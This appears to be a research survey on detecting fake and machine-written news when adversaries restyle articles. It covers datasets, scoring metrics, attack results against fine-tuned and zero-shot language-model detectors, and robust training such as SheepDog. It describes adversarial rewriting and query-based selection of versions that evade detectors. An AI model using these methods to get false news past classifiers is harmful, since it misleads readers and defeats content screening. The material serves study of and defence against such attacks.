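# Detecting fake and machine-written news when the writer controls the style

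## Two questions about a news article, and how detectors are scored

Fake-news detection uses software to screen news text, usually a classifier trained on articles that people have labelled. It covers two tasks that share many methods. Veracity detection means deciding whether an article's claims are true. Origin detection means deciding whether a person or a machine wrote the text, regardless of whether it is true. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have increased demand for both. *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports more than 15,000 French AI-generated news sites, with thousands more elsewhere.

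A false story that cannabis oil cures cancer can be written in different styles. A tabloid might open it with "Doctors FURIOUS as miracle oil melts tumours!" A newsroom version might begin "Cannabis oil is an effective treatment for several cancers, researchers reported on Tuesday." The second is calmer, but both are false, so a veracity detector should return "false" for each. An origin detector should consider only who or what wrote the text. If a person wrote the first version and an LLM produced the second from it, the detector should return "human" for the first and "machine" for the second.

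In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024) ran the veracity half of this test on an actual article making the cannabis-oil claim. RoBERTa, a language model they had trained to spot fake news, flagged the original but not two versions that an LLM had rewritten in a different style, although the claim had not changed.

### True or false, human or machine

The two tasks give four kinds of article.

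| | A person wrote it | A machine wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| True | A newswire reporter's accurate dispatch | An LLM's accurate restatement of an official disaster warning |
| False | A parody site's story that new Republican senators had pledged to abolish food stamps | The cannabis-oil story after an LLM has rewritten it as sober news |

The food-stamp story comes from *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017). More than 115,000 social media users shared it before PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, gave the story its lowest rating.

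For several years researchers worked with only part of this table. According to Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, earlier studies either assumed that people wrote all news or counted all machine-written news as fake. To test the effect of the second assumption, Su, Cardie and Nakov trained a detector on true articles, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and on false articles written only by ChatGPT. It caught only 26 percent of the false articles that people had written. The detector had most likely learned to treat human authorship as a sign that an article was true. This is an example of a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in a dataset but has no reliable link to the question asked.

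The opposite mistake is to use an origin detector as a filter for falsehood. *CrisisFake* (2026), which deals with social media posts during disasters, gives the example of a real victim who uses an LLM to translate a message or correct its grammar. A filter that rejects machine-written text may suppress that message, and it will let through a false rumour that a person wrote.

An article's origin can still matter apart from its accuracy. In October 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attributed about 100 articles in at least 20 news outlets to an influence campaign by users in Iran (Сизов, 2026, *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях*). Many of them described how the war in Iran was hurting Americans. An editor would want to know that the author of such a column did not exist, even if every statement in it was accurate. Machine-written errors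 can also appear in the news without anyone intending to deceive. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, keeps a running list of AI mishaps at outlets including the *Mississippi Free Press* and the *New York Times*.

Readers are poor at judging whether a person or a machine wrote a news text. For *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 1,054 people to rate news fragments on separate scales for human or machine authorship and for authenticity. Across 2,318 judgments, the authorship ratings for machine text and human text did not differ significantly. About 98 percent of the fragments were machine-written, which makes the comparison lopsided, but the average authorship rating for each of the six LLMs was also close to the midpoint of the scale.

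### Why style looked like evidence

The idea that lies sound different has a respectable history in the courtroom. From the 1960s, psychologists in Sweden and Germany assessed children's testimony in trials for sexual offences. This work led to the Undeutsch hypothesis, named after the German psychologist Udo Undeutsch, which holds that accounts of events a person has lived through differ in quality from invented ones. *Proposing immersive virtual reality scenarios for validating verbal content analysis methods* describes a good account as one that sets actions in a time and place, fits them into a chain of events, and includes conversations that suit the situation. Steller and Köhnken later turned the idea into 19 criteria, and *The Strategic Meaning of CBCA Criteria From the Perspective of Deceivers* cites meta-analyses in which truthful accounts scored higher on them.

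Wu and colleagues cite the hypothesis as a reason people expect real and fake news to differ in style. This stretches the hypothesis considerably, because it concerns witnesses recalling their own experience, and a news writer, honest or not, is usually reporting somebody else's. Its criteria also concern an account's content more than its tone. Even when assessing witnesses, experts don't rely on it alone. *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* notes that they also have to gather context from the case file or an interview.

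The better argument for using style is that unreliable outlets write differently from trusted ones. *Truth of Varying Shades*, by Rashkin, Choi and colleagues, compared trusted newswire articles with articles from seven satire, hoax and propaganda sites. The unreliable articles used second-person words such as "you" 6.7 times as often, strongly subjective words 1.5 times as often and superlatives 1.2 times as often. They used numbers less than half as often. All these differences were statistically significant. Swear words had the largest ratio, at 7.0, but they were most prominent in satire, which is not meant to deceive.

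So style helped identify which outlets to distrust, but it did so through the habits of particular writers, which an LLM makes easy to change.

### What the adversary controls, knows and must keep

Surface features, such as style, sentiment, fluency and framing, are properties of wording that can change while the claims stay the same. A rewriting attack rewords an article to change a detector's verdict without changing the core claims.

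*MANTIS* (2026), a benchmark and training method for fake-news detectors, sorts the changes an adversary can make to a story into three dimensions. Writing style ranges from mainstream news to tabloid, emotional expression ranges from neutral to intense, and framing ranges from public information to posts that urge people to engage and share.

They can also choose the generator. *AI chatbots will happily create fake news articles* (Sood, 2026) reports on an investigation in which leading chatbots still produced convincing fake articles, ChatGPT most easily. If one company refuses an adversary, they can use another model, and it need not be very powerful. In the study by Loth and colleagues, readers rated text from freely downloadable models with 7 billion parameters no differently from text by GPT-4o. False articles in a newsroom style are already in use. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media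 Brands* reported that Russian impersonation of trusted news brands rose 850 percent in one year.

The adversary's knowledge of the detector varies more. Wu and colleagues assumed none. Their attack had an LLM rewrite false articles in the style of a mainstream publisher and true articles in the style of a tabloid, without consulting the detector. An adversary able to submit articles to the detector could try several versions and publish one that passes. With full access to the model, they could compute its loss on each version, which rises as the detector assigns less probability to the correct label, and pick the version with the highest loss. *MANTIS* uses the same rule for defence, to choose difficult training examples.

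The Wu design rewrites false articles to sound respectable and true articles to sound like a tabloid. Someone who wants a lie to pass has much more reason to do the first than the second. The second rewriting is a useful test of whether a detector labels true news as fake because of its tone, but a single score over both kinds of article does not separate that error from failing to catch false news that sounds respectable.

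The adversary can change anything in the article except its false claim. *MANTIS* writes this as a condition, c(T(x)) = c(x), where x is the article, T the rewriting and c(x) the core claim. If the condition holds, the rewritten article keeps the original's label. If it fails, the test is invalid, because a detector should change its verdict when the rewriting softens a false claim into a true one. Two annotators therefore checked 60 pairs of original and rewritten articles, and agreed after discussion that 58 had kept their factual claims. That is a good rate on a small sample, but a few of the attacks counted as successful in any such experiment may have changed the claim rather than fooled the detector.

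### Two ways to build a detector

A fine-tuned detector is a pretrained language model, commonly BERT, RoBERTa or DeBERTa, that researchers train further on labelled examples, adjusting its weights until its output matches the labels. A zero-shot detector gets no labelled examples of the task. To judge veracity, the user asks a general-purpose LLM whether an article is real or fake. To judge origin, a common approach is to measure how predictable the text is to a language model. Fine-tuned detectors did better in tests by Wu and colleagues on unaltered political news, where RoBERTa scored 87.4 on the F1 scale explained below and GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, scored 69.6 without training. However, a fine-tuned detector learns to use whatever separates the two sets of labelled articles, whether or not it has anything to do with truth.

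### The datasets

Six collections recur in the research on veracity.

| Dataset | Contents | Period | Who supplied the labels | What the label judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact (in FakeNewsNet) | Political news: 432 fake, 624 real | Running collection, released 2018 | PolitiFact's journalists and experts | Single stories |
| GossipCop (in FakeNewsNet) | Celebrity news: 5,323 fake, 16,817 real | Running collection, released 2018 | GossipCop's ratings for fake; the outlet E! Online for real | Single stories if fake, a whole publisher if real |
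| LUN (Labeled Unreliable News) | 13,995 trusted articles, 60,481 unreliable | Site list from November 2016 | *US News & World Report*'s list of fake-news sites | Whole publishers |
| ISOT | 21,417 real articles, 23,481 fake | March 2015 to February 2018 | Reuters for real; sites flagged by fact-checkers for fake | Whole publishers |
| LIAR | 12,836 short statements | Mainly 2007 to 2016 | PolitiFact's editors, on six levels | Single statements |
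| Weibo21 | Chinese social media posts: 4,488 fake, 4,640 real | December 2014 to March 2021 | Weibo's moderation centre for fake; the checking service NewsVerify for real | Single posts |

The last column is the most important. PolitiFact's staff check each story they rate, but when a dataset takes its labels from publishers, nobody has checked the individual articles, and a detector can score well by recognising a publisher's house style. ISOT is the clearest example, since all its real articles come from Reuters. Cultural Cartography's *corpus isot fake news* records that ISOT's makers used PolitiFact and Wikipedia to decide which websites were unreliable.

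The GossipCop dataset combines labels based on ratings of individual stories with labels based on the publisher. The GossipCop site rated entertainment stories from 0 to 10, and Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (2018), in *FakeNewsNet*, labeled those scoring under 5 as fake. Almost 90 percent of the site's stories scored under 5, which left too few true ones, so they filled the real class with everything they collected from E! Online. Weibo21, introduced in *MDFEND* (Nan, Cao and colleagues, 2021), contains only single posts, on nine subjects ranging from health to the military.

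About a quarter of the unreliable articles in LUN are satire, mostly from *The Onion*. LIAR consists of statements averaging 18 words rather than articles, so there is little style to detect.

Experiments often use only part of a collection. Wu and colleagues drew balanced subsets of 450 articles from PolitiFact, 7,916 from GossipCop and 7,500 from LUN, and kept a fifth of each for testing. The PolitiFact test set therefore has 90 articles, and each accounts for 1.1 percentage points of accuracy. A gap of three or four points between two detectors is a difference of about three or four articles.

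### The scores

Nearly every score is calculated from a table of right and wrong verdicts, with "fake" as the positive class. This one, from Verma's *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of ISOT, shows how a simple word-counting classifier did on 7,766 test articles.

| | Verdict: fake | Verdict: real |
|---|---|---|
| Actually fake | 3,536 true positives (TP) | 44 false negatives (FN) |
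| Actually real | 24 false positives (FP) | 4,162 true negatives (TN) |

The 44 false negatives are fake articles that would get through. The 24 false positives are legitimate articles that the system would suppress.

| Measure | Formula | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all verdicts that are right | (TP + TN) / all articles | 7,698 / 7,766 = 99.1% |
| Precision: share of flagged articles that are fake | TP / (TP + FP) | 3,536 / 3,560 = 99.3% |
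| Recall: share of fake articles flagged | TP / (TP + FN) | 3,536 / 3,580 = 98.8% |
| F1 for the fake class | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.990 |
| Macro-F1: average of the F1 for each class | (F1 fake + F1 real) / 2 | (0.990 + 0.992) / 2 = 0.991 |
| False positive rate: share of real articles flagged | FP / (FP + TN) | 24 / 4,186 = 0.57% |

These are in-distribution results, meaning that the test articles come from the same collection as the training articles.

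Macro-F1 is a fairer measure than accuracy when the classes are unequal in size. In the full GossipCop collection, a detector that called every article real would be 76 percent accurate. Its F1 would be 0.86 for the real class and zero for the fake class, so its macro-F1 would be 0.43.

The false positive rate matters most when fakes are rare. Suppose the classifier above kept its error rates on a site carrying 100,000 articles, of which 1,000 were fake. It would catch about 988 of the fakes, but it would also flag 0.57 percent of the 99,000 real articles, or about 568. Its precision would drop from 99 percent to 64 percent. In origin detection, each false positive wrongly labels a person's writing as machine-written.

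Most detectors produce a score, which becomes a verdict only once somebody sets a cut-off. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids that choice. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake article gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one:

AUROC = P(score of a fake article > score of a real article), with ties counting as half.

An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. Verma shuffled the labels at random to check the software and got an AUROC of 0.497, close to the expected 0.5.

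Two further measures deal with rewriting. The attack success rate is the share of correctly judged articles whose verdict becomes wrong afterwards:

Attack success rate = articles right before and wrong after / articles right before.

The union attack success rate, which *MANTIS* introduces, covers several rewritings of each article and counts the attack as a success if any of them works:

Union attack success rate = P(wrong on at least one rewriting, given right on the original).

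With a single rewriting the two are identical. With several, the union rate comes closer to what an adversary could achieve by trying versions until one passes, and the difference can be large. *MANTIS* tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GossipCop and counted the articles that exactly one of three rewritings had turned into errors. Style alone caused 41, emotion alone 42 and framing alone 82. A test that varied only style would have missed 124 of those 165 errors.

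Both attack measures are hard to interpret without the detector's score on the original articles. A detector that labels every article fake has an attack success rate of zero, because its label never changes, but it mislabels half of a balanced test set.

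## What happens to fake-news detectors when an article is rewritten

Veracity detectors without special training perform worse when someone changes an article's presentation but not its claims. Researchers agree on this even when they disagree about the remedy, and they have seen it with several kinds of rewriting, in English and Chinese, and in detectors ranging from small fine-tuned classifiers to large recent LLMs. The size of the loss is much less settled, and depends on the collection of articles, the kind of rewriting and, for some detectors, which research group produced the rewrites.

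### Publisher style

Wu and colleagues tested 13 detectors against an attack that rewrites false stories in the style of a mainstream outlet and true stories in the style of a tabloid. Four of the detectors were networks designed for fake news, six were fine-tuned language models and three were zero-shot LLMs. All 13 performed worse under the attack on all three collections. The table gives macro-F1 before and after the attack for four of them.

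| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| BERT (fine-tuned) | 85.0 → 72.3 | 74.5 → 69.0 | 81.0 → 56.4 |
| GPT-3.5 (zero-shot) | 69.6 → 42.1 | 56.3 → 39.6 | 80.0 → 59.6 |
| LLaMA2-13B (zero-shot) | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |

RoBERTa lost 11.2 points on PolitiFact, 3.1 on GossipCop and 29.7 on LUN. Random guessing would score about 50 on these balanced test sets, so RoBERTa lost more than nine-tenths of its advantage over guessing on LUN and about an eighth on GossipCop.

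Wu and colleagues argue that swapping styles hurts detectors more on LUN because its training data leads them to rely more on style. LUN labels articles by publisher, and its false class mixes satire, hoaxes and propaganda, each with a recognisable style. Wu and colleagues also say that LUN's test articles come from sites absent from the training set. That is hard to reconcile with their description of the split as random, but their argument about style doesn't depend on it.

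The GossipCop results are harder to explain. The dataset's true stories all come from one outlet, so house style should be a strong cue there too, yet disguising it reduced RoBERTa's performance only a little. Perhaps the detector relied on something that restyling doesn't change, such as which celebrities the stories are about.

LLaMA2-13B had the largest drop in the study, 38.3 points on LUN. On a balanced set, a detector that gave every article the same label would have a macro-F1 of 33.3, and a lower score is possible only if more than half the verdicts are wrong. LLaMA2-13B ended just below 33.3 on LUN and at 25.8 on GossipCop. These LLMs are several generations old, and even with two or four labelled examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 scored only between 38 and 43 on the rewritten PolitiFact articles.

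A further test in the same paper helps to separate false stories that are accepted from true stories that are rejected. Wu and colleagues repeated the attack with a second mainstream outlet and a second tabloid. Changing the mainstream outlet from CNN to the *New York Times*, which affects only the false stories, moved RoBERTa's score on LUN by about one point. Changing the tabloid from the *National Enquirer* to *The Sun*, which affects only the true stories, raised the score from 52.5 to 68.3. So roughly half or more of RoBERTa's loss on LUN came from true articles that it rejected when they were written in the style of the *National Enquirer*.

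### Rewording with no target style

Some of the damage might come from rewording itself, whatever the style. Das and Dodge (2025) tested this in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* by running 17 detectors, from decision trees to a fine-tuned Llama, on plain paraphrases of true and false COVID-19 news. Paraphrases by a GPT model lowered the detectors' F1 scores by 0.8 to 4.8 points. Paraphrases by Pegasus, an older model built for summarising, lowered them by 3.1 to 6.8 points.

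Rewriting had no consistent effect on detectors' scores on LIAR, a collection of short political statements. We can learn little from this result, because the detectors had to choose among six grades of truth and scored only about 0.2 on the originals (on a scale from 0 to 1), so their scores had little room to fall.

Rewording alone probably lowers detector performance by a few points, and the publisher attack often lowered it by several times as much. Das and Dodge examined which words had driven the changed verdicts and found that the paraphrases had often shifted an article's sentiment, even when a standard similarity score rated the two versions as close in meaning. They suggest that these shifts may explain the failures, but they have not demonstrated it.

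### Sentiment

*Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth, 2026) tested how sentiment affects fake-news detectors. Because earlier work had linked negative sentiment with fake news and positive sentiment with true news, the researchers had an LLM rewrite false stories to sound positive and true ones to sound negative, with instructions to keep the facts.

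When the articles were rewritten, RoBERTa's score fell from 81.3 to 59.8 on PolitiFact. On GossipCop, where publisher style had lowered it by only 3 points, it fell from 74.1 to 58.0. The zero-shot LLMs Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B lost between 4 and 5.5 points, though their initial scores were lower.

Tahmasebi and colleagues made a positive, a negative and a neutral version of every test story, true or false, and counted the changes in Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts. The PolitiFact test set has 45 true and 45 false stories. On the originals, the model correctly classified all the true stories and 22 of the false ones, a recall of 49 percent for false stories.

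Rewriting the false stories in a neutral tone made the model miss 10 of the 22 it had caught before, but it also caught 4 it had previously missed. That left 16 of the 45 false stories caught, so recall fell to 36 percent.

| Version | Caught before, now missed | Missed before, now caught | False stories caught (of 45) | Recall | True stories flagged (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 22 | 49% | 0 |
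| Neutral | 10 | 4 | 16 | 36% | 5 |
| Positive | 4 | 7 | 25 | 56% | 12 |
| Negative | 2 | 10 | 30 | 67% | 13 |

A writer who made false stories cheerful, as the original hypothesis suggested, would have had more of them caught. Macro-F1 still fell from 72.7 to 64.2 for the positive versions and 68.9 for the negative ones, because the model labelled more true stories as false.

Tahmasebi and colleagues suggest this is because news agencies try to report events neutrally, while fake news uses positive or negative emotion to persuade. If the model has learned this pattern, it is more likely to classify a story as fake the further its tone is from neutral. A positive rewrite replaces the anger with enthusiasm, so the story still doesn't sound like a news agency's, whereas a neutral rewrite removes the emotional cue.

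The difference between ten stories and four is small, but it also appears in GossipCop's much larger test set. There the model caught 267 of 792 false stories in their original form. It missed 128 of those 267 after a neutral rewrite, 26 after a positive one and 34 after a negative one. It also flagged more than half of the true stories as false after a positive or negative rewrite, up from a fifth in their original form.

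Tone can't fully explain these results, however, because the neutral version also turned 5 correct verdicts on true PolitiFact stories into errors, and a sober tone should have helped those stories. Rewording itself seems to change some verdicts in both directions, and it probably accounts for a few of the 10 fake stories that escaped detection when rewritten.

### Style, emotion and framing together

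*MANTIS* tested its three kinds of rewriting together. It moved false stories towards the sober end of each dimension and true stories towards the sensational end. The table shows macro-F1 scores on PolitiFact for detectors with no defence, with the union attack success rate in the last column.

| Detector | Original | Style | Emotion | Framing | Union rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 89.8 | 81.5 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 17.1% |
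| DeBERTa (fine-tuned) | 88.9 | 85.2 | 90.1 | 80.6 | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (zero-shot) | 70.9 | 52.2 | 56.4 | 54.0 | 46.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B (zero-shot) | 72.7 | 54.2 | 60.0 | 54.2 | 20.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (zero-shot) | 79.5 | 59.1 | 66.5 | 53.4 | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (zero-shot) | 80.4 | 60.9 | 58.4 | 56.8 | 24.7% |

Large, recent models also did worse on rewritten articles. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost between 19 and 24 points, and Qwen2.5-72B lost 26 under framing. Both judged the original articles much better than Llama-3.1-8B did, but scored not far above it on the rewritten ones.

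Whether the three kinds of rewriting fool a detector on the same articles depends on the detector and the collection. Llama-3.1-8B judged about 885 GossipCop articles correctly before rewriting, and its union rate of 34.9 percent means that it misjudged about 309 of them after at least one kind of rewriting. It misjudged 165 of those, just over half, after only one kind, most often framing.

The results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on PolitiFact are quite different. It judged 73 of the 90 originals correctly, but misjudged 18 of those after at least one type of rewriting. Framing alone reduced its number of correct verdicts by 17, so it must have accounted for at least 17 of the 18 failures. An adversary who already had the framing rewrite would have gained almost nothing from the other two.

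A detector's average score can hide changes in its individual verdicts. On GossipCop, none of the three fine-tuned detectors that *MANTIS* tested (BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa) lost more than 3.4 points under any rewriting, and RoBERTa's score rose slightly under framing. Yet between 15 and 18 percent of their correct verdicts flipped under at least one version, so a true story that a detector had accepted could be rejected once rewritten. The scores stayed nearly level because rewriting also corrected verdicts that had been wrong.

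The two papers' results on emotional tone also conflict. Tahmasebi and colleagues found that a fine-tuned DeBERTa caught only 40 percent of the false PolitiFact stories once they were neutral in tone. The false stories in the *MANTIS* test were also neutral and came from the same 90-article test set, but DeBERTa classified about 90 percent of all articles correctly, so it must have caught at least about 80 percent of the false ones. RoBERTa lost 21.5 points in one paper's emotional test and nothing in the other's, although the directions of the rewriting also differed. Some neutral rewrites evidently fool a trained detector badly and others don't fool it at all, so a loss measured with one set of rewrites is weak evidence about another.

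The effect also appears in Chinese. *MANTIS* tested four zero-shot LLMs, of 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 1,350 posts from Weibo21. Averaged over the models and the nine subjects, macro-F1 fell from 69.5 to 51.9 with style rewrites, 50.8 with emotion rewrites and 45.7 with framing rewrites. Framing caused the largest drop in every subject. It cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 67 percent to 36 percent, well below chance.

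### Trained detectors and general-purpose models

In the publisher-style results on PolitiFact and GossipCop, and in the three-way test on PolitiFact, zero-shot LLMs lost more performance than fine-tuned detectors. Trained detectors lost more in *Truth over Tricks*, where Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a different design. They used an LLM to give articles a chosen feature, such as positive or negative sentiment, formal or informal tone, or simple or complex words. They then linked the feature to the label in the training data and reversed the link in the test data. For example, if false articles were negative in training, they were positive in the test.

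The detectors trained on the biased data lost most of their accuracy. Wan and colleagues left BERT and DeBERTa unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of each. Averaged over 16 collections, the BERT detector's accuracy fell from 78.1 percent to 9.1 percent when the planted cue was sentiment and to 7.0 percent when it was word choice. Accuracy that low means that the classifier had learned the cue almost perfectly and was applying it where it now indicated the wrong label. Two zero-shot LLMs, Mistral and Llama 3, lost at most about 6 points because they had never seen the biased training data. Their accuracy also had less room to fall, since it started at only 53.9 and 58.8 percent.

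The two designs measure different weaknesses. Wan and colleagues show how readily a detector learns a shortcut when its training data contain a strong one. The publisher and framing attacks show which shortcuts detectors have already learned, whether from labelled news or from the general text used to train LLMs. A newsroom can't choose between the two kinds of detector based on results from either design alone.

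They also tested the reversal without rewriting, by sorting existing articles. On GossipCop, DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 79.1 to 25.6 percent when the link between truth and perplexity (how unpredictable the wording is to a language model) differed between training and test. So although detectors trained on GossipCop seem to withstand the publisher attack, they haven't necessarily learned to ignore wording.

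Some newer models may be steadier, at least when entertainment stories are rewritten as hard news. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, had an LLM rewrite 50 true celebrity stories from GossipCop in that style. If a gossipy style had made the models suspicious, they should have flagged fewer stories as fake after the rewrite, but the number stayed at 5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and rose from 11 to 16 for GPT-5.2, from 1 to 2 for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 0 to 1 for Gemini 3 Flash.

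This limits the claim that models judge by style, but only narrowly. Lai didn't rewrite false stories or make sober stories sensational, and the rewrites were on average 40 percent shorter than the originals, so the models also had less text to judge. The very low error rates of Claude and Gemini are also hard to interpret, because a model that accepts nearly everything will rarely flag a true story. The study measured how many false stories were caught for only one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which caught about half.

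Lai also reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 changed its verdict on some articles that hadn't been rewritten. It had flagged 249 true entertainment stories as fake. When given the same question and the same text in a later session, it reversed 94 of those verdicts, even with its randomness setting at zero. The model had already got these articles wrong, so they probably included many close calls. Still, some of the flips that researchers attribute to an attack might have happened without one. Such noise can't explain a fall in macro-F1 from 80 to 57, but it could account for a good part of a low attack success rate.

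### Confident errors, layer by layer

A detector that is wrong but unsure can pass the article to a person, while one that is confidently wrong will not. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) examines whether detectors are unsure or confident when they misjudge rewritten articles. It uses the articles rewritten by Wu's group and three zero-shot models: LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

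A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that verdicts given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. To measure this, researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin, averaged over the bins and weighted by their size:

ECE = sum over bins of (verdicts in bin / all verdicts) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

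Zero is perfect. A model that was always 95 percent confident and right half the time would have an ECE of 0.45.

Singh and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to see where a verdict forms. An LLM passes text through a stack of layers, 28 or 32 in these models, and each layer updates a list of numbers. After the last layer, a final step turns that list into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens applies this final step after every layer, which shows the answer the model would give if it stopped there. In the middle layers, the most probable word is often not an answer, so only the upper layers are informative about the verdict.

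On the original articles, an answer emerged at around layer 22 of 32. Confidence then exceeded accuracy for a few layers, until the last layers lowered it. On LUN, this left LLaMA-3-8B almost perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.016 and 86.9 percent accuracy.

The correction failed on the rewritten articles. Averaged over the four versions of the publisher attack, accuracy fell to between 56 and 69 percent of its original level, and ECE rose by 0.23 to 0.35. On LUN, confidence stayed near 95 percent through the upper layers while accuracy was at or below chance. Under the most damaging version, accuracy was significantly below 50 percent for every model on every collection, and as low as 31 percent for Qwen2.5-7B on GossipCop. Sending only low-confidence verdicts to a human reviewer would therefore miss many of the errors an attack causes.

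Singh and colleagues didn't break the errors down by class, so their results only partly show whether the models were accepting fake stories or rejecting true ones. For LLaMA-3-8B on LUN, accuracy was about 37 percent in the two versions that used the *National Enquirer* and about 59 percent in the two that used *The Sun*. Only the true stories differ between those pairs, and they make up half the test set, so the 22-point gap means the model rejected about 44 more of every 100 true stories when they imitated the *National Enquirer* than when they imitated *The Sun*.

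Sensational and emotional rewrites raised ECE by 0.22 to 0.40, while objective and neutral ones changed it by no more than 0.10. This seems to conflict with the finding that a neutral tone hides fake news best. Part of the difference is that these figures pool true and false stories. A neutral rewrite can hide a lie, but it can also make a true story more acceptable, and the two effects offset each other. Pooling can't be the whole explanation, because in the PolitiFact counts from Tahmasebi and colleagues, accuracy was lowest on the neutral version even with both classes pooled (62 percent, against 64 for positive and 69 for negative). "Sensational" is also a stronger change than "positive", and Singh and colleagues note that all their rewrites came from GPT-3.5, whose sensational prose may have made every article sound alike.

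Singh and colleagues also raise the more basic doubt that sensational rewrites may simply be unusual text, on which a model would do worse at any task. They say the most important experiment still to do is to give the same models the same rewritten articles and ask for something unrelated to truth, such as the topic. If the models also got the topics wrong, the layer-by-layer results would mostly reflect the odd prose and would be weak evidence of how models judge truth. But unusual text would not explain how neutral rewrites got 10 of 22 false stories past Llama-3.1-8B, since sober news prose is among the most ordinary text such a model sees.

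## The view that detectors can be trained to ignore style

Several of the groups that exposed these failures also think better training can fix them. They argue that a detector relies on style because tone predicts the label in collections such as ISOT, so it can fit the training data without learning much else. Robust training adds copies of each article with the tone changed and the label kept. Tone then predicts the label much less well, and the detector has to learn some other difference between true and false stories. The aim is for its verdict to stay the same across all versions of an article.

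### Reasons to think the weakness is learned

Some of the best evidence comes from further experiments in which Wan and colleagues planted cues such as sentiment in the training data. Using AntiVax, a collection of tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, they varied how often a cue agreed with the label. DeBERTa's accuracy rose with the rate of agreement and came close to 100 percent when the two nearly always matched. When they reversed the cue in the test data, accuracy fell as training went on. They also tested whether detectors trained with a sentiment cue could tell positive texts from negative ones in two standard sentiment datasets. The detectors were up to 26.7 percent more accurate at this than before, although nobody had trained them to do it.

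There is also a theoretical case. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked out what a classifier gains by ignoring a property that shouldn't matter. Applied to news, let z be a style and X(z) the article as it would read in that style. A detector f is counterfactually invariant to style if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of styles z and z′.

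Suppose the detector moves to a new collection where the relationship between style and truth differs, but the share of false articles and the causes that shape the text are the same. Veitch and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the style-blind detector with the lowest loss on the old collection also has the lowest loss of any style-blind detector on the new one. The simplest such condition is that the label shapes the text, as a film's star rating shapes the wording of its review.

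The theorem compares style-blind detectors only with each other. If an article's text holds few clues to its truth apart from style, even the best style-blind detector will often be wrong, though its verdict won't change when the style does.

In 2021, X(z) was hard to obtain. Veitch and colleagues noted the difficulty of changing a document's sentiment automatically, so they used statistical penalties in training instead of rewritten pairs. LLMs have since made the pairs much easier to produce. In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) used an LLM to write alternative versions of medical notes, so that a classifier would predict the diagnosis without depending on which caregiver had written the note. A caregiver's writing habits are reasonably comparable to a publisher's house style. Their method outperformed existing methods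 for learning to ignore such features when the test data differed from the training data.

### Asking for the same verdict on every version

SheepDog, the detector that Wu and colleagues built in response to their own publisher attack, applies the invariance condition almost literally. GPT-3.5 rewrites every training article twice, once in a sober tone and once in a sensational or emotional one. True and false articles both get both treatments. RoBERTa then gives each of the three versions a probability of being fake, and training minimises the sum of three losses:

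L = L_style + L_news + L_reasons.

The style loss uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p, q) = sum over the two classes of p × log(p / q).

The divergence is zero when p and q are identical. Suppose the detector gives a false article a 90 percent probability of being fake, its sober rewrite 40 percent and its sensational rewrite 85 percent. With the original's probabilities as p, the divergence is 0.55 for the sober rewrite and 0.01 for the sensational one. The style loss is their average, 0.28. Nearly all of it comes from the sober rewrite, which is the style a liar would choose to avoid detection.

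A detector could bring the style loss to zero by making the same prediction for every article. The classification loss, L_news, prevents this. It is the cross-entropy on the original article, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the detector assigns to the correct label.

For the reasons loss, an LLM checks each false training article for four faults: no credible sources, conflict with reputable sources, false or misleading information, and biased opinion. The detector has to predict which faults the LLM found. For true articles, the correct answer is always none.

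The table gives macro-F1 for plain RoBERTa and then for SheepDog, on the four versions of the publisher attack and on unaltered articles.

| Style given to true / false articles | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| *National Enquirer* / CNN | 76.2 → 81.0 | 71.0 → 74.5 | 52.5 → 85.6 |
| *National Enquirer* / *New York Times* | 75.0 → 79.9 | 70.5 → 74.4 | 53.6 → 86.1 |
| *The Sun* / CNN | 78.3 → 82.4 | 72.6 → 76.0 | 68.3 → 87.9 |
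| *The Sun* / *New York Times* | 77.1 → 81.2 | 72.0 → 75.9 | 69.5 → 88.3 |
| Unaltered | 87.4 → 88.4 | 74.1 → 75.8 | 82.1 → 93.0 |

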